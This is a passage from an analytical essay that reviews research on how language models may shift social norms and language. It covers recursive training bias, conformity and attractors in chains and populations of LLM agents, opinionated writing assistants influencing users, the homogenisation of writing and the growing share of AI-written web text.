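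In the test, the model read a human biography and chose between two professions, such as nurse and physician. The gap score is the squared difference between the model's accuracy for men and for women, averaged across professions. The score was 13.2 after the model trained on human text.

| How the model wrote and trained | After round 1 | Highest | After round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continued human openings, weights carried forward | 15.8 | 20.4 | 19.4 |
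| Continued human openings, restarted each round | 17.5 | 18.3 | 17.9 |
| Wrote from examples, weights carried forward | 16.4 | 18.8 | 13.5 |
| Wrote from examples, restarted each round | 16.4 | 19.7 | 18.9 |

The gap grew in the first round in all four settings, while scores on a general knowledge test fell by less than two points. This supports Proskurina and colleagues' main claim that bias can worsen before other abilities clearly decline. When the model continued human-written openings and kept its weights from one round to the next, the changes also followed existing stereotypes. For example, it became relatively better at recognising female nurses and male professors.

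Later rounds were less consistent. In one setting the gap returned almost to its starting point, but the model's accuracy at choosing professions had also fallen from 80% to 72%, and its knowledge score was close to chance. A model that is getting worse at a task may look fairer because it makes more mistakes about everyone. A separate measure, how often the model preferred a stereotypical sentence to an alternative, started at 58% and ended between 56% and 62%.

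When the model continued human openings, people had written nearly half of each new corpus. The copying formula predicts that a majority association will grow and then level off in that case, which roughly matches the run that restarted each round. But the experiment does not provide a value for the formula's exponent, because the researchers did not vary how often the training text linked each profession with men or women. The evidence also comes from only one very small model and one kind of bias.

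### From grammar to norms

Most of these experiments measure words, grammar or style, but linguistic forms are sometimes closely linked to social norms. *Losing our Tail, Again* (Vanmassenhove, 2025) describes earlier experiments in which translation systems usually rendered the English "president" as the masculine *président* rather than the feminine *présidente*, and the feminine plural *présidentes* disappeared. French speakers disagree about feminine job titles, so a system that drops these forms favors one side of a dispute about norms, even if it drops them only because they are rare.

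Retraining can also erode content. *Recursive LLM Degradation in Biomedical Question Answering* (2026) compared models trained on earlier models' answers with models trained repeatedly on human data. The first group became worse at naming the right diseases and chemicals, and the source text supported less of what they wrote. This makes it more plausible that rules and opinions could disappear too, although medical answers have a standard of correctness that most norms lack.

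The prediction that rare variants are at greatest risk carries over best, because sampling affects rare sentences about manners as it does any other rare sentences. Regularisation is a more speculative guide. If models prefer simple rules as they prefer regular verbs, a norm could lose its exceptions, starting with those that writers seldom mention. A rule against interrupting people might survive while the exception for emergencies disappeared. We can't infer how quickly this would happen from the change of "wrung" to "wringed", because an exception to a norm usually has a reason that a writer can state, and "wrung" has none.

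Guo and colleagues' quality filter preserved vocabulary and structure, but Riis's theory implies that preserving these does not necessarily protect minority views.

These experiments also leave out the people who decide what to publish. Liapis and Panagopoulos call retraining a closed technical loop and contrast it with an open social loop, in which people or institutions choose which machine-written text persists. Someone who disagrees with a chatbot about how to treat guests can rewrite its advice or publish an objection, but few people would defend a rare construction such as the cleft sentence. Minority norms with committed supporters may therefore last longer than rare constructions, though this does not protect norms that people follow without writing about them.

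Researchers could test how norms change across generations by starting several chains with different shares of text for and against the same rule, then checking each generation's answers and advice about it. If all the chains ended with the same level of support for the rule, that would point to the models' prior, whereas chains that started on opposite sides of 50% and moved further apart would point to conformity.

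## Experiments in which models pass messages to one another

Norms could also change while models exchange text, without retraining. Some researchers study such exchanges in chains, in which each model receives text only from the one before it. Others use populations of agents, usually copies of one model, each with its own prompt and sometimes its own memory.

### Chains of summaries

Acerbi and Stubbersfield used material from five earlier experiments with people and preregistered their predictions. For each experiment they ran five chains, in which the January 2023 version of ChatGPT shortened a text three times in a row. The prompt allowed ChatGPT to omit information but did not specify what kind.

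All five predictions held. The last column shows how much more of the predicted content survived, on average over the chain.

| Content predicted to survive | Example | Compared with | Advantage, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stereotypical | A wife cooks for her husband's boss | Details that contradict gender stereotypes | 6 |
| Negative | A passenger has a nasty cold | Positive events | 12 |
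| Social | A student has an affair with a professor | Non-social details, such as the weather | 32 |
| Threat-related | A shoe's strap can sprain an ankle | Other statements about the product | 52 |
| Negative, social or biologically counterintuitive | The hairs of a chin become spiders | Other content in two invented myths | 8 |

These are content biases. The experiments did not test for conformity, because they did not vary how common a detail was. Forgetting can't explain the biases, since the model had the whole text in its prompt at every step.

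ChatGPT reached these results somewhat differently from people. In the original stereotype study, people early in the chain kept more of the details that contradicted stereotypes, and only those later in the chain favoured stereotypical ones. ChatGPT favoured stereotypical details from the first summary. It also kept gossip better than other social information, whereas people had kept both equally well, possibly because most of the gossip in the story used was negative.

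Most of the change happened in the first summary, and the text then stayed fairly stable. A single summary is therefore enough to introduce the bias. ChatGPT's summaries of the same story also varied little, so five chains provide less evidence than five different stories would.

### Measuring an attractor

Perez and colleagues ran much longer chains, of 50 steps each, in their telephone-game experiments. They used six models and 20 starting texts, from scientific abstracts to insulting comments. The models had one of three tasks, which were to rephrase the text, to take inspiration from it or to continue it. The researchers ran five chains for each combination of model, starting text and task, and used software to score every text for toxicity, positivity, difficulty and length.

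To locate an attractor, they fitted a straight line to the scores at the start and end of the chains:

final score = I + s × initial score

Suppose I is 0.6 and s is 0.2, with positivity measured from −1 to 1. A text that starts at −0.9 ends at 0.42. If another 50 steps followed the same rule, it would reach 0.68, and it would eventually settle at the attractor's position, I/(1 − s), which is 0.75. The rule leaves a text with that score unchanged. The attractor's strength is 1 − s, or 0.8, which is the fraction of the distance to the attractor that a text covers in 50 steps.

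A strength of 1 means that the final score does not depend on the initial one. The chains could still end at different scores, because the slope would also be zero if their final scores were random. The method also can't represent two attractors, because a straight line of this kind has only one fixed point. This may matter for the two Llama models, whose texts split into two clusters of positivity.

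The less a task constrained the model, the stronger the attractor was. Attractor strength was highest for "continue", 0.22 to 0.42 above "rephrase" (95% interval), with "take inspiration" in between. Perez and colleagues confirmed this by asking one model for changes that ranged from "very minor" to "radical". Length was the only property that did not follow the pattern. Toxicity had the strongest attractor of the four properties, and it was located close to zero toxicity.

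One starting text was a furious comment to someone who had mocked the writer's service in Vietnam. When GPT-3.5 was asked to continue the text, it had produced a loving farewell to a dead friend after 50 rounds. When it was asked to take inspiration from the text, 50 rounds led to an essay on empathy and authentic relationships. Even rephrasing removed the insults and left a polite note ending the friendship. All three tasks moved the text towards the same norm of courtesy, but only rephrasing preserved the quarrel.

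Unlike ChatGPT's summaries, many of these texts kept changing after the first step. On one task, Mistral-7B initially produced less toxic text than Llama3-8B, but after nine steps Llama3-8B's text was much less toxic than Mistral-7B's. Testing only single answers would therefore have given the wrong ranking for long exchanges.

### Conventions in a naming game

A model in a chain sees one text at a time, so it has no majority to follow. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) had groups of 24 agents play a naming game, in which each agent meets many partners. In each interaction, a program picks two agents at random, and each chooses a letter from a list of ten without seeing the other's choice. Both gain 100 points if the letters match and lose 50 if they don't. An agent's prompt lists its last five interactions and scores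 but doesn't mention that the agent belongs to a group.

The agents had no reason to seek agreement across the group, but they reached it with all four models tested. Groups of up to 200 also settled on one letter after a similar number of interactions per agent.

Groups settled on some letters more often than others. This was unsurprising when the list included "A", since most agents picked "A" before they had any experience. But groups also came to favour one letter when individual agents had shown no preference at the start. In a game with only Q and M, agents running Llama 3.1 chose M 51% of the time in their first interaction and 49% in their second, and neither figure differed significantly from an even split. In their third, they chose it 56% of the time, and their groups went on to favour M.

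Ashery and colleagues traced the preference to particular memories. Agents repeated their letter 99.4% of the time after a match and switched 97.3% of the time after a mismatch. After two mismatches in a row, an agent chose M 85% of the time if its partners had said Q and then M, but chose Q only 45% of the time if they had said M and then Q.

The paper's description of this as collective bias without individual bias is true only of agents with an empty memory. A researcher could find the bias in a single agent by giving it each history separately and comparing its choices. It is a content bias that appears only in some contexts, and interaction between agents creates those contexts. An opinion survey that asks a model each question in a fresh conversation could miss similar preferences.

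Ashery and colleagues also tested whether a committed minority could overturn a convention. Once a group had agreed on one letter, they introduced agents that always used the other. The share of committed agents needed ranged from 2%, about one agent in a group of 48, to a majority of 67%. It depended so heavily on the model and the letter that a single threshold for language models would mean little. Groups gave up the letter they were biased against much more readily than the one they favoured, and groups running Llama 3.1 abandoned the less favoured letter without any committed agents. For people, Ashery and colleagues cite a laboratory experiment that put the threshold at about 25%.

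Agents have a reason to expect that others will use a shared letter, but nobody thinks they ought to, so it is a convention rather than a social norm in Bicchieri's sense.

### When chance picks the winner

Tanaka studied a naming game without points, in which one agent speaks and another listens. In the accompanying model, each agent has a probability x of saying A. The speaker says one label at random according to its own x, and the listener's probability then moves a fraction α of the way towards the label it heard:

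x′ = (1 − α)x + αy

Here y is 1 if the speaker said A and 0 if it said B. Even an undecided speaker has to say one label or the other, and the listener then becomes a little more likely to repeat that label. An early random choice can therefore grow into a consensus, a process called drift. If agents could pass on their exact probabilities instead, a group in which everyone was undecided would stay undecided.

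Tanaka then added a slight preference h for A, which raises the log-odds of saying it, exactly like the content bias s. From an even start, the probability that A wins is approximately

1 / (1 + e^(−Nh/α))

where N is the number of agents. For example, let h be 0.01 and α be 0.5. A wins 54% of the time in a group of 8, but almost always in a group of 800. Chance and preference matter about equally when N is near α/h, which is 50 in this example. If speakers send several labels at once, the preference becomes decisive in smaller groups, because each message contains less noise.

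Experiments with GPT-4o, in which agents chose between the labels "Dog" and "Cat", showed the same transition. The winning label varied from run to run in groups of 8, but "Cat" won consistently in groups of 800. A few runs with a handful of agents therefore can't show which norm a model favours. Unanimity in a large group also doesn't show that its members weighed the alternatives, since a slight preference for one word can produce it.

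The speed of agreement helps distinguish drift from conformity. Under drift, the number of interactions needed to reach agreement should grow with the square of the group's size. Conformity depends on the proportion of agents using each option, so large groups should need fewer interactions than that. In Tanaka's experiments with 2 to 32 agents, the number grew almost as fast as the square of group size, which favours drift. In experiments by Ashery and colleagues, it grew roughly in proportion to group size. The agents in the Ashery experiments earned points for matching and switched after nearly every failure to match, so the incentives may explain the difference.

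### Why the stronger model's label wins

All agents in these naming games ran the same model. *Who Is the Influencer?* (Minegishi, Feng and colleagues, 2026) instead mixed a small, a medium and a large model from one family, with eight agents running each. Each agent remembered the last 20 labels it had heard. Its memory started with only its model's label, a meaningless string such as "fmhja". The prompt contained no reward and no instruction to agree.

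In all seven families tested, which included versions of GPT, Claude, Gemini and Qwen, the strongest model's label won most often. Each of the three labels would win a third of the games by chance, but the largest Gemma 4 model's label won 78% of its 108 games. In games between two models, the stronger model's label won 67% to 83% of the time. No model clearly dominated when the researchers mixed three models of similar size from different families. Their labels won 39%, 36% and 25% of the games.

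The labels had no meaning, and an agent's memory did not show who had said what. The stronger model's success therefore can't come from better arguments, or from prestige bias. Minegishi and colleagues attribute it to how consistently each model repeats the majority label in its memory. If a label fills a share p of that memory, and there are only two labels, the probability that the agent says it is

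p + w p(1 − p)(2p − 1)

This is Boyd and Richerson's formula for conformity, with w in place of D. If an agent's own label still fills 70% of its memory, the agent says that label 95% of the time with the w of 3.0 that the researchers estimated for the largest Qwen 2.5 model, and 77% of the time with the smallest model's w of 0.8. Agents running the smallest model therefore help to spread their rivals' labels much sooner.

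Conformity makes these agents keep their own label only because their memories begin with 20 copies of it. The same formula implies that an agent running the large model would quickly abandon its label once that label was a minority of its memory. If the label filled only 30% of its memory, the agent would say it 5% of the time. The experiment did not test this directly by starting a large model in the minority. But the small model won 7% to 9% of the games in the three families the researchers analysed most closely. They attribute these wins to larger models adopting the small model's label once it had spread.

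The explanation has weaker support than the result. Minegishi and colleagues estimated w from the same games whose outcomes it was meant to explain, so they call the agreement a consistency test, not a prediction. They found that w increased with size in the three families with public weights, but in the commercial families their method could not distinguish large models from medium ones. They conjecture that larger models follow the majority more because they are better at learning from examples in a prompt.

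### Opinions with two stable outcomes

In *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, De Marzo and colleagues used opinions in place of arbitrary labels. They tested nine models on 100 pairs of opinions, from "gun control" versus "gun rights" to "cats" versus "dogs". Each group had 50 agents. At every step, one agent saw a list of the others' opinions and replied with the one it wanted to support. The agent had no memory and did not see its own earlier opinion.

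They describe the balance of opinion by m, the share of agents supporting A minus the share supporting B. It runs from −1, when everyone supports B, to 1, when everyone supports A. For almost every model and pair, the probability of choosing A closely followed

P(m) = ½[1 + tanh β(m + h)]

The function tanh is an S-shaped curve that rises from −1 to 1. A larger β means agents follow the majority more strongly, and a positive h means they prefer A. The log-odds of choosing A are 2β(m + h), so 2βh is a content bias. Each curve is for one model and one pair of opinions, so its S shape cannot come from pooling variants with different appeal.

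Groups of agents running Google's Gemma 3 27B always moved towards "gender self-identification" when they began evenly split between that and "biological sex classification". When only 30% of agents supported self-identification at the start, some groups moved towards it and others moved away. When 10% did, nearly all groups settled on biological sex classification. But groups always ended up supporting "renewable energy" over "fossil fuels", however few agents supported it initially.

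The equation explains both patterns. A group that prefers A can remain stuck on B if β is above 1 and the size of h is below

√(1 − 1/β) − artanh(√(1 − 1/β))/β

where artanh is the inverse of tanh. At β = 1.5, this limit is 0.14. Agents facing an even split may then choose A up to 60% of the time, and a group that starts with a large majority for B will still keep it. At β = 2, the limit is 0.27, and a group can be stuck on B even if agents facing an even split choose A 74% of the time. More than 60% of the opinion pairs were within the limit for Gemma 3 27B, compared with about 60% for a Gemini model and 30% for GPT-5 mini. In further runs that started with a 95% majority for the less favoured opinion, the limit correctly separated the pairs that stayed there from those that recovered.

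De Marzo and colleagues also added stubborn agents that never changed their opinion, and later removed them. In the gender example, 35 of them tipped a group of 50, which kept its new opinion after they were removed. In an energy example, the group recovered even from 225 stubborn agents. According to their equations, when agents have no preference (h = 0), 5 stubborn agents are enough to tip a group of 50 at β = 1.5, and about 10 are enough at β = 2. Agents respond to the opinions they see, so a minority could have the same effect by posting more often than everyone else.

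In the paper, a group counts as "misaligned" if it supports the opposite of what it would have chosen from an even start. This stretches the word, because nobody designed these models to prefer pasta to pizza, and on many of the political questions it is unclear which opinion, if either, an aligned model should support. The experiment does show that a group can keep an opinion its members would not choose from an even start, so lock-in can occur without retraining.

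### Comparing how strongly models conform

The studies use different formulas, but researchers can compare the slope of the response at an even split. If the slope is 2, each extra percentage point of support for an option in the prompt raises the chance of choosing it by about 2 points near that split. Random copying has a slope of 1. The slope equals *a* in the exponent form, *β* in De Marzo and colleagues' formula when *h* is zero, and 1 + *w*/2 in Minegishi and colleagues' formula.

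| Family in Minegishi and colleagues | Slope for large model | Slope for medium model | Slope for small model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 | 2.7 | 2.6 | 2.3 |
| Qwen 3.5 | 2.5 | 1.8 | 1.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.0 | 1.4 |

Most of these models conform far more strongly to a list of labels than later popes did to their predecessors' choice of names. The opinion experiments also suggest strong conformity. Two stable outcomes require β above 1, so Gemma 3 27B must have exceeded that value on more than 60% of the pairs. De Marzo and colleagues also found that the larger of two models in a family usually had a higher β, but the difference was large in only one of three families.

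Formulas with the same slope can still disagree about rare options, as they do for people. With a slope of 2.7 and no preference for either option, the three formulas predict:

| Formula | Chance of choosing an option with 60% support | With 10% support |
|---|---|---|
| Exponent form, a = 2.7 | 75% | 0.3% |
| De Marzo and colleagues, β = 2.7 | 75% | 1.3% |
| Minegishi and colleagues, w = 3.4 | 76% | −14% |

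Boyd and Richerson's formula was not meant for values of D above 1, and any w above 1 gives an impossible negative probability for a sufficiently rare option. With w = 3.44, the highest estimate, the two-label formula works only if a label fills between 6 and 14 of the 20 places in memory. Minegishi and colleagues do not discuss this limit. They estimated w by least squares, which does not keep predictions between 0 and 1, and illustrated the formula with a 60% majority, where the problem does not arise.

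Their main result still holds, because it comes from counting which label won. Their tests of the group's movement also used the agents' observed responses instead of this formula. But w is best read as a ranking of models, and the slopes in the first table are rough. The formula can't predict what happens to a view held by one agent in ten, the case that matters most for minority norms.

The formula of De Marzo and colleagues has the opposite weakness. It gives an agent some chance of choosing an opinion that nobody holds, about 5% at β = 1.5. But an opinion appears in their prompt only when the prompt lists an agent who supports it. In a unanimous group, the prompt would not mention the alternative, so an agent would have to think of it on its own.

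Sampling temperature hardly affected β in the models checked, so it does not explain the conformity in these opinion experiments. If each answer were a single draw between two options with fixed probabilities, lowering the temperature from 0.5 to 0.1 would have made β five times as large. The effect may have been small because De Marzo and colleagues shuffled the agents' names and order for every query. A model might be almost certain of its answer to each list but give different answers to different lists, and the average would still be a smooth curve. The conformity would then come from how the model reads the list, and changing the temperature would barely change it.

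De Marzo and colleagues also tried five wordings of the prompt. The S shape appeared with all of them, but β and h changed enough to move some pairs across the boundary between one stable outcome and two. The measured slope therefore depends on the prompt as well as the model.

### What prompts can and cannot show about pretraining

Conformity to a prompt is different from conformity in training. A slope of 2.7 measures how a trained model responds to the share of agents its prompt lists in favour of something, but not how the model's weights responded to the share of training text that favoured it. A model could learn to reproduce the frequencies of views in its training text exactly and still follow majorities in its prompt, or it could exaggerate the common views in that text and ignore what other agents say.

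It is also unclear whether the models are responding to the opinions of other agents or only continuing a pattern. Pretraining teaches models to continue patterns, and forty-nine lines that mostly end in the same words form one. All five wordings of the opinion prompt described the lines as the views of other AI systems or of participants in a discussion. Researchers could separate the two explanations by presenting the same words as an unattributed list. A group of agents can get stuck on an opinion either way, so for many practical purposes the cause doesn't matter. But if the agents are only continuing a pattern, the results are a poor guide to how people would behave.

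Experiments with prompted agents can reveal the preferences that training has left in a model, such as the position of an attractor or the value of h, but they rarely show which stage of training produced those preferences. De Marzo and colleagues found that most pairs of models leaned the same way across topics. They attribute this to overlapping training text and similar alignment goals, though either alone could explain it.

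Perez and colleagues compared the base and post-trained versions of Mixtral-8x7B and Llama3-70B. Post-training shifted the attractors for length and difficulty but barely moved those for toxicity and positivity. Chains of base models also moved towards inoffensive text, so post-training can't be the only cause of that tendency. The researchers suggest that developers may have removed offensive text from the pretraining data. Post-training did strengthen the pull towards low toxicity, so it probably made insults disappear faster.

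Researchers could test this directly by training several copies of a model on different mixtures of two opinions, as in the earlier training experiments, and then using this design to measure β and h for each copy. If the training text only changes what a model prefers, h should rise with an opinion's share of the text while β stays the same. The formula fits the earlier finding that prompts had more effect on models trained on an even mixture of survey answers than on models with a clear preference.

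## Evidence from people who use language models

A norm can pass from one model to the next through people only if people adopt it from what the first model writes, it then spreads into public text, and developers train the next model on that text. Randomised experiments cover the first step fairly well, but researchers mostly have to rely on trends over time for the other two.

### Opinions from a writing assistant

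In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues asked 1,506 people to write a post on whether social media is good for society. Some wrote with an assistant that the researchers had set up to argue for one side. The assistant's side influenced both the opinions in the posts, as rated by 500 independent judges, and what participants said about social media in a survey afterwards.

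*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*, published in March 2026, reports a newer version of the experiment, made up of two preregistered experiments with 2,582 participants. According to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, the topics included the death penalty, standardised testing and voting rights for felons. After writing, participants rated their position from 1 to 5, and those who had seen the biased suggestions were almost half a point closer to the assistant's position than those who had not. This included people who accepted none of the suggestions. About three quarters of the participants with an assistant called its suggestions reasonable and balanced. Warning people about the bias, before or after they wrote, did not reduce the effect.

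The assistant influenced participants more than the same suggestions shown as static text, so writing with it must matter, even if participants also found the arguments convincing. In *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) studied how this happens by analysing 1,291 writing sessions and interviewing 19 writers while replaying their sessions to them. Suggestions typically appeared after a two-second pause, often before writers had worked out their own points. The writers then judged the suggested idea and built on it instead of looking for another. They felt in full control because they could always edit the text.

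Essays were more likely to cover a topic if the assistant had suggested it, even after the researchers accounted for text that writers had accepted directly. This result is only a correlation. The assistant continues what a writer has already typed, so it may suggest topics the writer was about to raise anyway.

People also publish much of what an assistant writes for them unchanged. In *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026), 1,501 British adults gave their views on political propositions as a rating, bullet points or a paragraph, and Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT turned these into a new paragraph. Participants could edit the new paragraph until it reflected their opinion, but they made changes only 23% of the time, mostly small ones. Some paragraphs may have needed no changes, but anything a model adds to a person's view will often remain in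 a text that readers take to be that person's own.

The opinion experiments probably overstate the effect of a single session with an ordinary assistant, because the researchers made their assistants argue for one side. They also surveyed people right after the task, so the effect may fade. They measured people's own attitudes rather than the expectations about others that sustain a social norm.

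### Indian writers and American suggestions

Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024), in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, used an assistant with no instructions to take a side. They recruited 60 Indians and 58 Americans who had always lived in their own country. Each participant wrote three short texts, about a favourite food, a public figure, and a festival or holiday, and a fourth requesting leave from work. While typing, 65 randomly chosen participants saw suggestions from GPT-4o.

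The model suggested pizza, sushi and Christmas by default, but switched to Indian suggestions once the text gave an Indian context. Indians often described worship and ritual when they wrote about Diwali without the assistant, but tended to write about sweets, gifts and family gatherings when they used it.

The average similarity between Indian and American texts, on a scale from −1 to 1, rose from 0.48 without suggestions to 0.54 with them. A program trained to tell Indian texts from American ones was right 90.6% of the time without suggestions and 83.5% with them. For the requests for leave, which contain no references to festivals or dishes, its accuracy fell from 82.9% to 60%. Better grammar can't explain all of the increase in similarity, since the assistant removed about as many errors from American texts as from Indian ones.

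The assistant made the Indian participants' writing more similar to unaided American writing (an effect of 0.22 standard deviations) and, to a lesser extent, made the Americans' writing more similar to unaided Indian writing (0.12). These effects are small, and the evidence for them is weaker than the reported p-values imply, because the main test treats 6,960 pairs of texts as independent when they came from only 118 people.

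Indian participants used a wider range of words with the assistant than without it, which brought them up to the American level, so convergence did not reduce variety on every measure. The experiment doesn't show whether they would keep writing this way without the assistant.

### A machine's discovery in chains of people

Another experiment tested how long something learned from a machine can last. *Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries* (Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues, 2025) reports on 1,155 people who played a game in which they collected points by moving through a network. The best strategy was to accept early losses to reach links worth 400 points each. People dislike losses, and of the 600 who played in all-human groups, only one discovered the strategy.

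Thirty groups each had five generations of eight players. In half of the groups, three of the first eight players were machines that had learned the strategy through trial and error. Each later player saw the average scores of five players from the previous generation and chose one to learn from, without knowing which were machines. In the first generation of learners, 90% chose a machine. In 9 of the 15 mixed groups, the strategy survived to the last generation, three generations after anyone had learned directly from a machine. Between 30% and 50% of the human learners in each generation could also put the strategy into words.

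The machines were not language models, and their strategy came with a visible score. In an accompanying simulation, the machines' discoveries did not last if learners copied someone at random rather than the best performer. Few norms have a score that shows which is better. The experiment makes it plausible that people will preserve a useful technique they learned from a machine, but it provides little evidence about whether they would preserve a custom such as tipping.

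### Words that people took from ChatGPT

A word that ChatGPT favours may appear in a written text because the model wrote it, but someone who says it in unscripted speech must have picked it up. Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, therefore studied podcasts, and their data now run to April 2026. They transcribed 824,634 episodes of spontaneous conversation, about 737,000 hours. They compared the use of each word that ChatGPT favours with the use of a weighted mix of words that it neither favours nor avoids. They chose each mix so that its use had followed the same course as the favoured word's before ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

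Between 13 and 18 months after the release, "delve" occurred in 44% more science and technology episodes than this comparison predicted. The increase was about 30% in business and education podcasts, while sports podcasts showed a slight decrease. Of the 36 words that ChatGPT favoured most, 28 became more common and 8 less common, but the change was statistically clear for only 13 of the words that rose and 2 of those that fell. The researchers tried 28 earlier dates as imaginary release dates and found no comparable rise.

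They also ran an experiment in which 496 people played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot. For each object, the chatbot used one of two words at random, such as "mug" or "cup". After three minutes of unrelated tasks, participants described new pictures aloud without the chatbot. They used the chatbot's word 58% of the time and the alternative 23%. Only 15 of them had noticed anything about the chatbot's vocabulary.

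Use of "delve" peaked around mid-2024 and then fell, ending 15% below the predicted level in science and technology podcasts and 35% below it in a general sample. A constant content bias would have kept it rising. "Boast", "meticulous" and "showcase" remained more common than predicted. Yakura and colleagues suggest that people began to avoid "delve" once it had become known as a sign of AI writing. This would be prestige bias in reverse, with people avoiding a word because of who uses it. Newer GPT models also use the word much less, which could explain part of the fall.

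Recognising the source of a word can put people off using it, as happened with "delve". But few people will recognise an opinion about tipping as typical of a chatbot, so a norm could more easily avoid that decline, as "showcase" did.

The podcast study and the word experiment suggest that using a chatbot can change a writer's preferred style, at least for a while. This also conflicts with Thejaswi and colleagues' assumption that the preference never changes.

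### Whether writing has become more uniform

If many people pick up the same habits, their texts should become more alike. Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025), in *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity*, measured how much texts differ in writing complexity. Their three collections cover January 2018 to November 2024, except for the news articles, which end in November 2023.

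| Texts | Change in variance after ChatGPT's release | Did detected AI use predict later variance? |
|---|---|---|
| 80,238 computer science abstracts | An existing decline became almost three times as steep | Yes (p = 0.036) |
| 318,490 stories on Reddit | A decline began | Yes (p = 0.002) |
| 379,583 local news articles | An immediate drop, then a decline | Not clearly (p = 0.11) |

The last column shows the results of Granger tests of whether earlier values of one series help to predict another. A positive result does not prove causation, because something else could influence both series. The Reddit result is also less reliable than its p-value suggests, because the test used 20 months of earlier values in a series of only 83 months. The drop in the news articles came so soon after the release that gradual adoption of ChatGPT is unlikely to explain it.

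Sourati and colleagues also had three language models polish 1,000 Reddit stories and 1,000 abstracts written before ChatGPT. Across these and other collections, polishing reduced the variance in complexity by 21% to 50% while mostly preserving the meaning. So language models can make writing more uniform. The trends on real platforms are consistent with this, but they don't show how much of the decline the models caused. They also concern style, and people can write in the same style while disagreeing about what is right.

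### How much public text models write

The share of machine-written text matters for later models, as well as its content. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) estimates that 22.9% to 24.4% of the web pages a crawler could reach in August 2026 contained text that a model had written or edited, and that the share is growing faster each year.

The share of pages with model-written text is higher among newly published pages than in a whole crawl, which also collects pages from before ChatGPT. A study of websites in the Internet Archive, summarised in The Decoder's *Researchers find AI text is making the internet more uniform*, found that about 35% of new English-language sites were written wholly or partly by models by mid-2025. In a crawl from July 2026, the Pew Research Center also found a share of 35% among pages dated after ChatGPT's release. But only 10% to 15% of pages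 carry a date that a program can read, and Pew cautions that these are not a random sample of the web.

Shares differ widely between platforms. *Machines in the Crowd* (2025) collects earlier estimates of roughly 40% for articles on Medium and Quora, over 5% for new English Wikipedia articles, 6% to 17% for peer reviews at leading machine learning conferences, and 2.5% for Reddit posts up to July 2024.

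The low estimates are the least certain, because a detector's false alarms distort the result most where machine text is rare. Suppose a detector catches 95% of machine-written posts and wrongly flags 2% of human ones. It will flag 4.3% of posts on a site where models write 2.5% of them, and 24.3% where models write 24%. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* corrects for such errors and for the make-up of its sample, which lowers its estimates substantially.

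If developers trained on the web exactly as crawled, the human share u would be about 76%. In the earlier example, 20% of human writers favour view A and models sample at a temperature of 0.7. With this human share, A would settle at about 18% of the corpus and 10% of the models' output, slightly below the 12% of output it would get if people wrote the whole corpus. Lock-in in this example would require a far lower human share.

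However, developers filter the web and add their own synthetic text, so u could be much lower in an actual corpus. It could also be higher in effect, because the estimates count human opinions that a model has only polished. If people adopt a model's words and opinions, text they write unaided will also contain some of its preferences. Yakura and colleagues conclude that human language is no longer an independent anchor for future models.

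### When users and a model trust each other

Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, study what happens when people learn from a language model that is also learning from them. In their mathematical model, N − 1 users and one language model estimate the same unknown number. In every round, each user makes a new, imprecise measurement and tells the language model what they believe and how sure they are. The language model combines these beliefs with its own evidence, and everyone sees the result.

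Two weights between 0 and 1 represent trust. The language model multiplies each user's stated certainty by λ1, and each user multiplies the language model's by λ2. A weight of 1 means trusting the other's belief as much as one's own, and a weight of 0 means ignoring it.

The users' mistake is to treat the model's belief as independent evidence, although it already contains what they told it. Suppose the model becomes one unit more certain. Each user's certainty then rises by λ2, and when the model next adds up what N − 1 users believe, its own certainty rises by

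(N − 1) λ1 λ2

If this product is above 1, each echo is larger than the last, so certainty from echoes grows exponentially, while certainty from new measurements grows only at a steady rate. The random errors in the first few measurements eventually outweigh everything learned later, and the group becomes more and more confident in a wrong number. If the product is 1 or less, the group eventually finds the right number.

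With 100 users, weights slightly above 0.1 are enough for lock-in. With a million users who each give the model a weight of 0.1, the weight the model gives each user, λ1, need only exceed 0.00001. But Qiu and colleagues note that people trust each source less as the number of sources grows, and a model could likewise trust each user less as the number of users grows. If the model averages its users' beliefs instead of adding up their certainty, λ1 is 1/(N − 1) and the product is λ2, so lock-in requires users to trust the model more than themselves. Qiu and colleagues do not estimate either weight for a real system, so we can't use the formula to determine whether ChatGPT and its users are above the threshold.

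The proof shows that the group almost never ends up at exactly the right number, but even a group that stays 1% off counts as locked in to a false belief.

The group here gets stuck because it is overconfident, whereas in the conformist lock-in described earlier it gets stuck because people favour the majority. Something similar could happen to beliefs about how many people approve of a norm, even though the norm itself may have no correct value to estimate. If a chatbot repeats its users' guesses about public opinion and the users take this as confirmation, they may become certain of a figure that nobody has checked.

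### Simulated users and real ones

Qiu and colleagues then simulated the loop with 100 agents running GPT-4.1 Nano. The agents started with opinions from a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. In each round, another copy of the model, presented as an authority, read all the agents' opinions and announced a combined view. The agents then updated their opinions, trusting the authority as much as the researchers had told them to. A larger model then placed each opinion on a scale from 0 to 1.

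The agents converged on all four topics, ending near 0.1 or 0.9. On the legacy of Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, for instance, their average rose from about 0.5 to about 0.9 in 200 rounds.

The mathematical model does not predict this, because people who only average one another's opinions would have stayed near 0.5. The agents or the authority must therefore have favoured one side or exaggerated whichever side was slightly ahead, as language models did in the experiments with groups of agents. The simulation gave the agents no new evidence, so it could not test whether overconfidence makes a group ignore the facts.

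Qiu and colleagues studied real users through WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 through a free website over about a year. They extracted more than five million concepts from the conversations and arranged them in a tree, with related concepts on the same branch. Diversity is high if two concepts drawn at random from users' messages are usually on distant branches. The main analysis covers the 2.5% of concepts most closely related to morality, politics or religion.

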